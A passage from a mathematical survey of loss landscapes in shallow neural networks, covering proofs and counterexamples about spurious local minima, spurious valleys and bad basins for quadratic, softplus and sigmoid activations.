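which is convex because each prediction is linear in A. Its gradient with respect to A is S/n, where

S = Σ_i r_i x_i x_iᵀ.

If S = 0, then A minimises g over all symmetric matrices, and no choice of hidden weights can give a lower value. The proof therefore only has to show that S = 0 at every local minimum over W. This is not immediate, because a small change of A that lowers g need not correspond to any small change of W.

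### The proof

The gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's weights w_j is (2/n) v_j S w_j, so at a critical point S w_j = 0 for every unit with a non-zero output weight v_j.

At least d units have positive output weights. If their weight vectors span all d dimensions, S maps every vector to zero, so S = 0 and the proof is complete.

If they do not span all d dimensions, they are linearly dependent, and there are coefficients c_j, not all zero, with Σ_j c_j w_j = 0. Set a_j = c_j/v_j, choose any direction b, and move each positive unit from w_j to w_j + t a_j b for a small number t. This changes A by

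t Σ_j v_j a_j (w_j bᵀ + b w_jᵀ) + t² (Σ_j v_j a_j²) b bᵀ.

The first sum is zero, since v_j a_j = c_j. The remaining term is t²q b bᵀ, where q = Σ_j v_j a_j² is positive. This has the same effect as adding a small unit that computes t²q(b·x)², and it changes the loss by (t²q/n) bᵀSb plus a term of order t⁴. At a local minimum, small changes cannot reduce the loss, so bᵀSb ≥ 0. Since b was arbitrary, S is positive semidefinite.

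The same construction with the negative units gives a negative q, so either these units span all d dimensions and S = 0, or bᵀSb ≤ 0 for every b. If neither the positive nor the negative units span all d dimensions, the two inequalities give bᵀSb = 0 for every b, and S = 0 because S is symmetric. Hence S = 0 at every local minimum.

The argument also shows that saddle points are strict. If S ≠ 0 at a critical point, some direction b has bᵀSb ≠ 0, and moving the units of the opposite sign lowers the loss in proportion to t². The theorem of Lee and colleagues therefore applies if the steps are small enough. The loss is a fourth-degree polynomial in the weights, so its curvature has no upper limit, and the required step size depends on the region that the weights pass through. The proof also gives no lower bound on the negative curvature, so it does not limit how long gradient descent may stay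 near a saddle.

The rank argument cannot prove this result. At W = 0, for example, the part of the Jacobian for the hidden weights is zero and the loss can be large, so the rank argument cannot rule out a spurious minimum there. The second-order argument shows that W = 0 is a strict saddle unless S is zero there.

### When the minimum is zero

The condition S = 0 is a linear relation among the n matrices x_i x_iᵀ, with the residuals as coefficients. Symmetric d-by-d matrices form a space of dimension d(d+1)/2. For almost all inputs, the matrices x_i x_iᵀ are linearly independent if n ≤ d(d+1)/2. All residuals must then be zero, so every local minimum fits the labels exactly, even if the labels are random.

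With 20 inputs, this covers up to 210 samples. The theorem requires at least 40 units, which have 800 hidden weights, or 3.8 per sample with 210 samples. With ten inputs the limit is 55 samples, so a network with 20 units trained on 100 randomly labelled samples has no spurious minima, but its minimum loss is positive. A run that stops at a local minimum has found the best quadratic fit.

Planted labels allow a smaller width. Suppose that the planted output weights are all non-negative and that the student's are too, with at least d of them positive. The loss is then

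L = (1/2n) ⟨A − A*, S⟩,

where A* is the planted matrix and ⟨·,·⟩ denotes the sum of products of corresponding entries. At a critical point ⟨A, S⟩ = 0, because S w_j = 0 for every active unit. At a local minimum the positive units also make S positive semidefinite, so ⟨A*, S⟩ ≥ 0 and L ≤ 0. The loss cannot be negative, so it is zero. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues state this result for d ≤ n ≤ cd², but the calculation does not use either limit. With enough samples, a student at zero loss must also reproduce the planted function, and Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, worked out how many this takes.

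The planted case also has a guarantee on computing time, assuming Gaussian inputs, more than d hidden units with equal output weights, and a sample size between a multiple of d log d and a multiple of d². Under these assumptions, the loss is small at every point where the gradient and any negative curvature are small. Several known algorithms find such points in a number of steps that grows polynomially in the required accuracy.

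### Experiments with 100 samples

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues repeated their softplus experiment with quadratic units, keeping n = 100, the planted output weights of one and the ten-start test. In one sweep they varied the width with the input dimension fixed at 20, and in the other they varied the input dimension with the width fixed at five.

| Sweep | Half of planted networks pass | All weights k(d + 1) | Hidden weights kd | Degrees of freedom of A |
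|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 20, k varies | k = 5.5 | 116 | 110 | 98 |
| k = 5, d varies | d = 25.4 | 132 | 127 | 117 |

The last column gives the number of degrees of freedom of a symmetric matrix of rank k, kd − k(k−1)/2. The subtraction is needed because many weight settings give the same A. For instance, if all output weights are one, multiplying W by any k-by-k rotation matrix leaves A = WᵀW unchanged. In 20 dimensions, five units have 90 degrees of freedom and six have 105, so the first sweep crosses one half as this count passes the number of samples. In the second sweep the count reaches 100 at d = 22, but the curve does not cross one half until d = 25.4.

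These experiments support the idea that extra parameters help, but they do not test the theorem. At d = 20 the theorem requires 40 hidden units, or 20 in its planted version, while the transition occurs at five or six. The experiments probably also trained the output weights, as in the softplus version, whereas the theorem fixes them.

The degrees of freedom probably matter, even though the student can always represent the planted network, because the output weights are trained. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) proves that v_j² − ½|w_j|² stays constant for every quadratic unit under gradient flow, a conservation law like the one for ReLU units. If the runs started from the same distribution as the softplus ones, then in 20 dimensions about 99.5 per cent of output weights can never change sign. A student with five units starts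 with all its output weights positive only once in 32 starts. In nearly all other starts it keeps at least one negative unit and cannot reproduce a planted matrix with five positive eigenvalues.

Such a student needs some other matrix that fits the labels. With 90 degrees of freedom and 100 samples, almost surely no rank-five matrix other than the planted one fits, so nearly every start fails. With six units, other fits become possible. This explanation matches the first sweep well. It matches the second less well, because there are enough degrees of freedom for other fits from d = 22, but gradient descent does not find them reliably until d = 25 or 26.

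In another plot, with random labels and 20 inputs, the loss reaches zero as the width grows. As in the softplus version, this requires both positive and negative output weights.

### Fixed output weights and a smaller width

Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, set all output weights to one and add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of squared hidden weights. For k ≥ d, they prove that every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, for any data and any convex, twice continuously differentiable loss. The proof above shows why d units are enough. Positive units alone only make S, plus a multiple of the identity from weight decay, positive semidefinite. But the network can only produce positive semidefinite matrices A, and over this smaller set, this condition and the gradient condition are together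 sufficient for a global minimum. The guarantee is weaker because the global minimum is only the best fit among functions that are never negative, so its loss can be large if the labels come from a planted network with negative output weights.

Their other theorem requires only that the width k and sample size n satisfy k(k+1)/2 > n, or roughly k > √(2n), and it covers widths below d. For 100 samples, this means at least 14 units. The theorem applies to the loss with an added term ⟨C, WᵀW⟩, where C is a random positive semidefinite matrix that can be arbitrarily small.

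The random term rules out critical points where all k weight vectors are linearly independent. At such a point, the sum of S, the weight-decay term and C would have to map k linearly independent vectors to zero. Symmetric matrices with this property have k(k+1)/2 fewer degrees of freedom than symmetric matrices in general, and varying the n residuals adds back at most n. If k(k+1)/2 exceeds n, the set of matrices C that permit such a critical point has zero volume, so a random C almost surely lies outside it. The hidden weight vectors are then linearly dependent at every critical point, and the second-order argument applies. Without the random term, the proof does not rule out spurious minima for exceptional data sets.

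### Trained output weights

When training also adjusts the output weights, spurious minima exist at every width. Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020), in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*, give a simple example. The labels come from a positive definite matrix, so they are all positive, while the hidden weights are all zero and the output weights are all negative. After any small change, the output weights are still negative, so the predictions are zero or negative and the loss is no lower. The point is therefore a spurious local minimum. Keeping the output weights fixed, with both signs present, prevents this because a unit with a positive output weight can always start fitting the labels.

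In the example, a path leads out of the local minimum without raising the loss. While the hidden weights are zero, the output weights can change freely without affecting the loss, and once one of them is positive, its unit can start to lower the loss. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) introduced a notion that disregards such flat minima. Take all weight settings with loss at or below some level. A spurious valley is a connected component of this set that contains no global minimum. If a loss has no spurious valleys, there is a path from every starting point to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

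For quadratic units with trained output weights and the squared loss, Venturi and colleagues proved that there are no spurious valleys if k ≥ 2d + 1. They suspected that k ≥ d would suffice, and Arjevani and colleagues have since proved this for every smooth convex loss of A.

Gradient descent may not find the path, however. Arjevani and colleagues consider a target that is negative everywhere and a starting point where the network's output is positive everywhere, with every output weight positive and v_j² > ½|w_j|² for every unit. By the conservation law, no output weight changes sign, so gradient flow either diverges or converges to a spurious minimum. These starting points fill a region of positive volume at any width. If the signs are random, they become rare in wide networks, because all k output weights have the wrong sign with probability 2^-k, or about one in a thousand for ten units.

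One unit of the right sign may not be enough, since a target with d positive eigenvalues needs d positive units. With ten inputs and 20 units of random sign, only 18 per cent of starts have the ten of each sign that the original theorem requires. With 30 units, 96 per cent have at least ten of each.

Kazemipour and colleagues remove the difficulty by adding the term α|x|² to the network, with a trainable coefficient α. At a critical point, the derivative with respect to α is zero, which makes the trace of S zero. With probability one over random starts, every spurious minimum or non-strict saddle that could trap training has a positive or negative semidefinite S. A semidefinite matrix with zero trace is zero, so any such point is a global minimum. They prove that stochastic gradient descent then converges to a global minimum for k ≥ d. Scaling all inputs to the same length has a similar effect.

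| Result | Output weights | Width required | Width for d = 20, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, any labels | Fixed, at least d of each sign | k ≥ 2d | 40 |
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, planted labels | Fixed, same sign as planted | k ≥ d | 20 |
| Du and Lee, weight decay | Fixed at one | k ≥ d | 20 |
| Du and Lee, random perturbation | Fixed at one | k(k+1)/2 > n | 14 |
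| Venturi and colleagues, no spurious valleys | Trained | k ≥ 2d + 1 | 41 |
| Arjevani and colleagues, no spurious valleys | Trained | k ≥ d | 20 |
| Kazemipour and colleagues, extra norm term | Trained | k ≥ d | 20 |

### Networks narrower than the input dimension

Width d is a sharp limit for worst-case data. Venturi and colleagues prove that for every width below d, some data distribution has arbitrarily bad spurious valleys. For example, take a single unit with two inputs, s and u, that are independent standard Gaussians, and let the target be s² − 0.9u². Under the population loss, the best fit with a positive output weight is 0.7s², with a loss of 2.16, and the best with a negative output weight is about −0.57u², with a loss of 2.67. Moving from the negative fit to the positive one takes the network's output through zero, where the loss is 3.63, so the negative fit is a spurious minimum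 that no descending path leaves. Two units, one of each sign, can fit the target exactly.

Typical data require fewer than d units, as the transition at five or six units in 20 dimensions suggests. Recent work has determined how far below d the favourable behaviour extends when the inputs are Gaussian, the loss includes weight decay, and d is large, with widths proportional to d and sample sizes proportional to d². *The Nuclear Route* (2025) shows that the global minima do not depend on the width once k ≥ d, and explains why smaller widths can also suffice. Weight decay favours matrices of low rank, so the best A often has rank below d, and a network with at least as many units as that rank can still represent it. With fewer units than that, the rank limit changes the global minimum and the equivalence with a convex problem fails.

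In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) studied whether training reaches these minima. They found that gradient flow converges to the global minimum of the regularised loss when the network's width is at or above a threshold smaller than d, and that narrower networks end at solutions with a higher loss. Their derivation uses methods from statistical physics and a simplified Gaussian model of the data. Simulations support it, but some steps lack a rigorous proof.

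The restriction to Gaussian inputs may matter a great deal. Arjevani and colleagues classify all critical points of the planted problem for Gaussian inputs and prove that other input distributions generally produce exponentially more. They see this as a warning against theories that rely on Gaussian data alone.

### Why the proof does not extend to softplus and sigmoid

For a general activation, the gradient condition for a unit with a non-zero output weight is h(w_j) = 0, where

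h(w) = Σ_i r_i φ′(w·x_i) x_i.

With quadratic units, φ′(z) = 2z, so h(w) = 2Sw is linear in w. If h vanishes at d linearly independent weight vectors, it vanishes everywhere. With softplus or sigmoid units, h is nonlinear and can vanish at all k weight vectors while being non-zero elsewhere, so its zeros at those vectors don't determine whether another unit could lower the loss.

Venturi and colleagues express this difference as a gap between two dimensions. The functions that networks with a given activation can compute, at any width, form a linear space whose dimension is the activation's upper intrinsic dimension. The lower intrinsic dimension is the number of hidden units a network needs to represent every function in that space. For quadratic units the space consists of the functions xᵀAx, so the upper dimension is d(d+1)/2 and the lower dimension is d.

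A network at least as wide as the upper dimension has no spurious valleys, for any convex loss and any input distribution. With that many units, the hidden weights can move, without increasing the loss, until the units' outputs span the whole space. The loss is convex in the output weights, so adjusting only these can then lower it to a global minimum. For quadratic units with ten inputs, this general argument requires 55 units, but the special structure of the matrix A reduces the number to ten.

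Both dimensions are finite for polynomial activations and infinite for softplus, sigmoid and ReLU. For any activation with infinite dimensions, at least two inputs and any width, Venturi and colleagues construct a data distribution whose squared loss has spurious valleys. Leaving such a valley requires the loss to rise by an amount that can be fixed in advance, however large. The valley has positive volume, so a random start has some chance of landing in it.

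The construction does not describe typical data, because it chooses the data after the width so that a network of that width fails. For ReLU and other activations whose output scales by c, or a power of c, when the input is multiplied by c > 0, Venturi and colleagues prove that valleys tend to lie at low loss. With high probability, there is a path from random hidden weights along which the loss never rises and ends within λ of the lowest loss any predictor could attain. The required width is proportional to 1/λ, up to a logarithmic factor. The path changes only the output weights, so the theorem does not determine where gradient descent on both layers ends.

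On a training set of n inputs, a function is a list of n values, so the upper dimension is at most n for every activation. A network with n hidden units therefore has no spurious valleys in its empirical loss, even with softplus or sigmoid units. For over-parameterised networks with fewer than n units, the intrinsic dimension does not determine whether the loss for a particular data set has spurious valleys.

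## Sigmoid and softplus networks with as many hidden units as samples

The loss of a sigmoid network with at least n hidden units can have spurious local minima, although a series of papers in the 1990s claimed that it cannot. That claim is stronger than saying the loss has no spurious valleys. Most of the argument for it is sound, and the flaw shows which spurious minima can survive in a very wide network.

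In 1995 Yu and Chen gave the theorem the form that later authors cite. For a sigmoid network trained on n samples, they stated that every local minimum is global if the network has at least n hidden units and some input coordinate takes a different value on every sample. Poston and others had published the first version in 1991, for networks with more hidden units than training samples. Yu followed in 1992 with a version for n − 1 hidden units, in which a constant added to the output can replace the missing unit. Ding and colleagues point out that Bianchini and Gori, in a 1996 survey, counted the theorem among the main results on neural network optimisation.

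### The full-rank argument and its gap

Let Z be the k-by-n matrix whose entry in row j and column i is the output of hidden unit j on sample i. The predictions are vᵀZ, where v is the vector of output weights. If Z has rank n, some v fits the labels exactly, whatever they are. For fixed hidden weights the loss is convex in v, so moving v straight towards that solution lowers the loss immediately. A point with positive loss where Z has rank n is therefore not a local minimum. This is the rank argument restricted to the output weights, whose rows in the Jacobian are the rows of Z, so it needs k ≥ n instead of p ≥ n.

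Z can have rank below n. If all hidden weights are zero, for example, every unit gives the same output on all samples and Z has rank one. With sigmoid or softplus units and distinct inputs, however, the hidden weights for which this happens form a set of zero volume, so an arbitrarily small change of the weights restores full rank. Li, Ding and Sun (2018) show in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* that it is enough for the activation to be analytic and have n non-zero derivatives at zero whose orders are evenly spaced, and they list sigmoid and softplus among the functions that qualify. Pure powers φ(z) = z^p do not qualify, because with one-dimensional inputs they give a matrix of rank one for every choice of weights.

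The argument proves that every bad point lies arbitrarily close to a point from which the loss falls steadily to the global minimum. According to Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, Poston and others proved this result using an unconventional definition of a local minimum. This result does not exclude local minima in the ordinary sense, which requires only that no nearby point has a lower loss. The small change that restores the rank may raise the loss slightly, and the weights may then have to move a long way before the loss drops below its original value.

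Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999) gave the first counterexample in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*. Their data are the four input patterns of XOR, which equals one when exactly one of two binary inputs is one. The network has three hidden units, one fewer than the number of patterns, as in Yu's version. They found a region of local minima with non-zero error and showed that the original proof is valid only under its unusual definition.

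### An example with three samples

The following example is an original calculation, not one taken from the literature. There are three samples with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and labels 0, 3 and 0. The network has k softplus units with φ(z) = log(1 + e^z) and a bias b_j in each unit:

f(x) = Σ_j v_j φ(w_j x + b_j).

Softplus is convex, so f is a convex function of x when all output weights are positive, and f(0) cannot exceed the average of f(−1) and f(1). The predictions closest to the labels under this constraint are 1, 1 and 1, which give errors of 1, −2 and 1 and a sum of squared errors of 6. The network makes these predictions whenever every hidden weight w_j is zero and Σ_j v_j φ(b_j) = 1. If the output weights are also positive, they stay positive under any small enough change of the weights, so no such change can bring the sum of squared errors below 6. These settings are therefore local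 minima at every width.

At width three and above, they are also spurious, because the network can fit all three labels exactly. Three units do this with hidden weights 1, −1 and 0, zero biases, and output weights of about −12.5, −12.5 and 29.3. A wider network can use the same three units and set the output weights of the others to zero.

The example shows where the classical proof breaks down. Start at the constant fit with three units and zero biases, and change the hidden weights from 0, 0, 0 to ε, −ε, 0. The matrix Z now has rank three, so an exact fit exists for these hidden weights, but the output weights it requires grow as 1/ε²:

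| Hidden weights | Output weights for an exact fit |
|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | −12.5, −12.5, 29.3 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0 | −1,200, −1,200, 2,405 |
| 0.01, −0.01, 0 | −120,000, −120,000, 240,005 |

Suppose that along this path the first two units share the output weight v and the third output weight is chosen to minimise the loss. The sum of squared errors is then 6(1 + c/3)², where c = 2v log cosh(ε/2) has the same sign as v. It is therefore just above 6 when v is positive and below 6 only when v is negative. If v starts at 0.5, the descent in the classical argument does exist, but both output weights must move by 0.5, however small ε is, before the loss falls below its starting value of 6.

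### Almost any smooth activation

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) had already constructed a bad local minimum for sigmoid, tanh, arctan and other activations in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*. Their example uses two hidden units and three specific data points, so it does not apply to wide networks. Ding and colleagues refute Yu and Chen with a theorem that covers any depth and every width from two hidden units upwards.

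Their construction generalises the constant fit. Every hidden weight is zero, every bias equals the same number a, and every output weight is 1/k, so the network outputs φ(a) on all samples. Now change the weights slightly. To second order, the output of a hidden unit on input x changes by a constant, plus a linear function of x, plus ½φ″(a)(δ·x)², where δ is the small new hidden weight vector. Ding and colleagues choose the labels so that the residual r satisfies three conditions:

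- its entries sum to zero, and it is orthogonal to every input coordinate (seen as a vector with one entry per sample);
- it is orthogonal to the product of any two different coordinates;
- its inner product with the square of each coordinate has the same sign as φ″(a).

The change in the sum of squared errors is 2⟨r, Δf⟩ + |Δf|², where Δf is the change in the predictions. The first two conditions remove every term of ⟨r, Δf⟩ that could be negative, and the third makes the remaining terms nonnegative, so the loss cannot fall, though the proof also has to control the terms beyond second order. In the three-point example, the residual r = (1, −2, 1) sums to zero, is orthogonal to (−1, 0, 1), and has inner product 2 with the squared inputs (1, 0, 1).

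Such labels exist if the constant vector, the coordinates and all their products are linearly independent. For generic inputs this holds when d²/2 + 3d/2 < n, which for 100 samples allows up to 12 input dimensions. The activation must also have non-zero φ, φ′ and φ″ at a, with φ″ continuous around it, and both sigmoid and softplus meet this condition. So for almost every set of 100 inputs in ten dimensions, there are labels for which a softplus network with biases has a spurious minimum, even with a million hidden units.

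Ding and colleagues choose labels to match the inputs, which limits their result. For given inputs, these labels form a set of measure zero, so the planted and random labels in the experiments with 100 samples would fall in it with probability zero. The result still refutes Yu and Chen, who allowed any labels, but it leaves open whether a wide smooth network has spurious minima on ordinary data.

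### Labels with a slope

In the three-point example, the spurious minimum at the constant fit disappears if the labels have any slope. Suppose the labels are −s, 3 and s for some s between 0 and 1. While all output weights are positive, the best convex prediction is the straight line 1 + sx, and its squared errors again sum to 6. A softplus unit with a non-zero hidden weight is strictly convex, so the network can approach a sloping straight line but cannot produce one exactly. With b_j = B, w_j = sB and v_j = 1/(kB) for every unit, the predictions tend to 1 + sx as B grows. For s = 0.1 and B = 20, the sum of squared errors exceeds 6 by only about one billionth, but it never reaches 6 at finite weights, so the minimum is now at infinity.

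Nor does another spurious minimum take its place. At a critical point, a unit with a non-zero output weight must satisfy three equations, one each for its output weight, hidden weight and bias. If z_i denotes the input to the unit on sample i, the last two equations force r_i φ′(z_i) to be proportional to 1, −2, 1 on the three samples. The first equation then becomes

c [g(b_j − w_j) − 2g(b_j) + g(b_j + w_j)] = 0, with g = φ/φ′,

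where c is the constant of proportionality. For softplus, g has the derivative 1 − log(1 + e^z)/e^z. This increases with z, so g is strictly convex and the bracket is positive unless w_j = 0. Hence either c = 0 and the loss is zero, or every hidden weight is zero. In the latter case the predictions are constant and the errors are proportional to 1, −2, 1, which is possible only if the labels at −1 and 1 are equal. (When all output weights are zero, a separate check shows that the point is not a local minimum.) For every other choice of labels, the loss of this network has no spurious minimum at finite weights, at any width.

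Ding and colleagues also prove that the set of labels that produce a spurious minimum can have positive rather than zero volume. This holds for generic inputs in sigmoid networks with one input dimension, at least six samples and at least as many hidden units as samples. Small changes to the labels then no longer remove the minimum.

Ding and colleagues start their proof with a network that has a single hidden unit. The unit has three weights, v, w and b, so a critical point imposes three linear conditions on the residual and leaves it n − 3 degrees of freedom. Varying the weights adds three more, so the label vectors for which a single unit has such a critical point can fill a region of positive volume in n dimensions. With three samples, a generic critical point has zero residual. Ding and colleagues find a strict local minimum of the single-unit network, meaning that the loss is higher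 at all other nearby points. A strict minimum survives small changes to the data. They then make k copies of the unit and divide its output weight among them in positive shares, which gives a local minimum of the wide network with the same loss. This minimum is spurious because the wide network can fit the labels exactly.

The proof needs at least six samples because it requires six vectors to be linearly independent: φ, φ′, xφ′, φ″, xφ″ and x²φ″, each evaluated on all samples. The theorem covers only the sigmoid, but the construction appears to carry over to softplus, for which the corresponding functions are also linearly independent. For networks with smooth activations and more than one input, neither theorem establishes spurious minima for a positive volume of labels.

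The published version of the paper, *Suboptimal Local Minima Exist for Wide Neural Networks with Smooth Activations* (2022), describes such minima as common in wide networks, meaning that they exist in a broad range of settings. The theorems do not estimate how many training runs end in one. Christof proves, under fairly general assumptions, that spurious minima still exist after adding a penalty on the size of the weights, for an open set of combinations of labels and penalty strengths.

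### One or two samples

The classical claim is true with very little data. Ding and colleagues prove that a single unit trained on one sample with a non-zero label has no spurious minimum exactly when the activation has no local minimum or maximum with the value zero. If the unit's output is not zero, adjusting the output weight lowers the loss. If it is zero, a small change to the unit's input can make the output positive or negative, and one of these lowers the loss. The quadratic activation z² does not meet the condition because its lowest value is zero, but z² + 0.01 does.

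For two samples with different one-dimensional inputs and two hidden units, they prove that no spurious minimum exists if the activation is analytic, has a slope that is never zero, and is non-zero at the origin. Sigmoid and softplus meet these conditions. Both results extend to wider networks because, from any point that is not a global minimum, the loss can be lowered by changing only a subnetwork with as many units as samples.

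These results at first led Ding and colleagues to conjecture that over-parameterised networks with strictly increasing smooth activations never have spurious minima on generic data. Their proof failed at three samples and three hidden units, and trying to repair it led them to the counterexample. The three-point softplus example has exactly these dimensions.

### Output signs and width

The all-positive minima in the three-point example suggest that spurious minima become rarer as networks get wider. If each output weight starts positive or negative with equal probability, all k start positive with probability 2^(−k), which is one in eight for three units and about one in a thousand for ten.

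This count leaves out some spurious minima where all hidden weights are zero, the prediction is the constant 1, and one output weight is negative. A second-order calculation shows that such a point is a minimum when |v_m|e^(b_m) is larger than 1 plus the sum of v_j e^(b_j) over the other units, where m is the negative unit. A large bias places the negative unit where softplus is almost straight, so changing its hidden weight adds a lot of slope and hardly any of the downward curvature needed to fit the labels. The other units can cancel the slope only by adding upward curvature. With two negative units the point is always a saddle, because their hidden weights can change in opposite directions and cancel each other's slope.

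At most one output weight starts negative with probability (k + 1)/2^k:

| Hidden units k | All output weights positive | At most one negative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

Neither column is a failure rate, because output weights can change sign during training. A network that starts with all of them positive may turn one or two negative and escape the spurious minimum, while one that starts with several negative weights may lose them before it fits the data. The starting signs would determine the outcome only if training preserved them, and softplus units, unlike ReLU units, have no exact conservation law that could ensure this. The table also covers only one set of labels, for which a finite spurious minimum exists. It makes a decline in the failure rate with width plausible, but measuring that decline requires training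 runs.

### What survives: no bad basins

Li and colleagues replaced the false claim with a weaker, true one. They define a basin as a closed and bounded set of weight settings with strictly higher loss at all points just outside it, and call a basin bad if it contains no global minimum. The loss has no bad basins if the inputs are non-zero and distinct and the last hidden layer has at least n units. This holds for any continuous activation and any loss that is convex in the predictions.

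The proof starts with analytic activations that satisfy the derivative condition. For these, the full-rank argument shows that any point can be moved by an arbitrarily small amount to one from which a strictly decreasing path leads towards the global minimum. This rules out bad basins, because a decreasing path that starts close enough to the bottom of one could not cross the higher loss around it. Li and colleagues then approximate an arbitrary continuous activation, such as ReLU, by analytic ones and show that the absence of bad basins carries over to the limit.

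For one hidden layer, the intrinsic dimension argument already gives a stronger result at the same width, that there are no spurious valleys, bounded or unbounded. Li and colleagues add results for deeper networks and show what can happen with fewer than n units.

Flat spurious minima remain possible because they are not basins. In the three-point example, the spurious minima form a connected surface of dimension 2k − 1 in a weight space of dimension 3k. At width two or more, a path leads off this surface without raising the loss. Along this path, one unit's contribution to the constant prediction shifts to the other units until its output weight is zero. Its hidden weight then changes, which does not affect the predictions. Finally, its output weight becomes negative, which lowers the loss.

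Petzka and Sminchisescu call such a set a *non-attracting region* of local minima, a term from Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers. Every neighbourhood of the region contains a point from which a non-increasing path leads to a lower loss. They prove that these regions exist in arbitrarily wide sigmoid networks, shallow or deep. They also prove that in sufficiently wide networks whose later layers do not widen again, every spurious minimum belongs to such a region.

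### The width at which bad basins disappear

Having more parameters than samples does not by itself rule out bad basins. Li and colleagues consider networks with one input and no biases, and show that for every width below n, some choice of activation and labels produces a bad basin. With k hidden units, such a network has 2k parameters, so at width n − 1 it has almost twice as many parameters as samples.

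The activation in that result depends on the width, and less is known about fixed activations. Li and colleagues define the transition width as the smallest width that removes all bad basins for generic inputs at any depth.

| Activation | Example | Transition width |
|---|---|---|
| Twice continuously differentiable, with φ, φ′ and φ″ non-zero at zero | Softplus | More than 1, at most n |
| Piecewise linear, with φ and φ′ equal to zero at zero | max(0, z − 1) | More than (n − 1)/2, at most n |
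| φ(cz) = cφ(z) for all c > 0 | ReLU | None, since no basins exist at any width |

The lower limit for softplus comes from a single hidden unit trained on three or more samples, so we can infer little from it about over-parameterised networks. The sigmoid is not in the table because its second derivative is zero at the origin. For piecewise linear activations of the second type, the transition width grows in proportion to the number of samples.

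In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's hidden weights by a positive constant c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the predictions unchanged. A curve of constant loss therefore runs from every weight setting to infinity, so no bounded set of weights can have higher loss all around it, and the loss has no basins. It can still have many spurious minima. The absence of bad basins is therefore a weak guarantee, and for ReLU it holds even when training fails.

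For 100 samples in ten dimensions, the theorem applies from 100 hidden units, or 1,200 parameters including biases. In the planted softplus experiment, every run succeeded with 13 or more units. The theorem does not cover a width of 13, so it cannot explain this result.

### What this means for gradient descent

A path along which the loss never rises helps gradient descent only if the algorithm follows it. Li and colleagues use the function (1 − uv²)² to illustrate the absence of bad basins. Its points with negative u and v = 0 are local minima with a loss of 1, while the global minimum is zero. From any point with v ≠ 0, moving u alone towards 1/v² steadily lowers the loss to zero.

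Gradient flow often fails to reach the global minimum, even though the function has no bad basin. A short calculation, not in their paper, shows that the flow keeps 2u² − v² constant. If u starts negative and v² starts below 2u², this quantity stays positive, so u can never reach zero. The flow then shrinks v to zero and stops at a loss of 1. This happens in about 30 per cent of cases when u and v start as independent standard Gaussians.

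The same thing happens in the three-point softplus example. Near a constant fit with all output weights positive, the loss increases quadratically in every direction that leaves the surface of minima. Gradient flow from any nearby start therefore returns to the surface, usually at a slightly different point. These starts fill a region of positive volume, so if the initial weights have a density that is positive everywhere, the success rate of a softplus network on these labels stays below 100 per cent no matter how many hidden units it has. The calculation does not give the size of the shortfall, which may be tiny in wide networks.

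The name "non-attracting" is thus misleading about training, since Petzka and Sminchisescu acknowledge that steepest descent can end on such a region. They conclude that one cannot prove from the shape of the loss alone that gradient descent always succeeds on fully connected sigmoid networks. A proof must also use the initialisation, the randomness of the algorithm, or assumptions about the data. They are optimistic about training in practice, because the minima they construct are degenerate and a sensible initialisation is unlikely to lead to them. They also expect stochastic gradient descent to escape eventually, since its noise moves the weights along the flat surface until they reach an exit.

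In the three-point example, the network can escape the spurious minimum where an output weight reaches zero, so a network whose output weights are all well above zero must drift a long way first. At the constant fit, single-sample steps keep moving the weights because the individual errors of 1, −2 and 1 cancel only on average. At a global minimum with zero loss, every error is zero, so the steps stop. Single-sample noise therefore favours the exact fit over the spurious one, but no theorem mentioned here bounds how long the escape takes.

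The weights can also diverge even when the loss has no bad basins. Li and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with a one-dimensional example, min(1 + e^t, (1 − t)²), which has no bad basin and a global minimum of zero at t = 1. Gradient descent from t = −1 moves left forever, and the loss approaches 1. The sloping labels in the three-point example cause the same kind of descent in a softplus network, where the sum of squared errors tends to 6 as the biases grow.

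Researchers are still studying how bad minima arise in wide networks and how they fit with the favourable large-scale structure of the loss. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, describe current understanding as incomplete. They examine the copying step from the sigmoid proof and ask which ways of dividing a unit's output weight among its copies preserve a minimum and which turn it into a saddle.

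## Duplicated hidden units and minima at infinity

The copying step in the sigmoid proof predates that proof. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that every critical point of a network with k hidden units gives rise to lines of critical points in a network with k + 1 units. Extra width therefore never removes the critical points of smaller networks, and at most turns minima into saddles.

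### Copying a hidden unit

Take a critical point with hidden weights w_1, …, w_k and output weights v_1, …, v_k. Add a unit with the same hidden weights as unit k, and divide the output weight v_k between the two copies. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, write the result as a line with one free parameter γ, which can be any real number:

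- hidden weights: w_1, …, w_k, w_k
- output weights: v_1, …, v_(k−1), (1 − γ)v_k, γv_k

The two shares add up to v_k, so the predictions and residuals are the same at every γ. The gradient also stays zero. The derivative with respect to each copy's output weight is (1/n) Σ_i r_i φ(w_k·x_i), the same sum as in the smaller network, where it was zero. The derivatives with respect to a copy's hidden weights are those of the original unit multiplied by 1 − γ or γ, so they are zero too.

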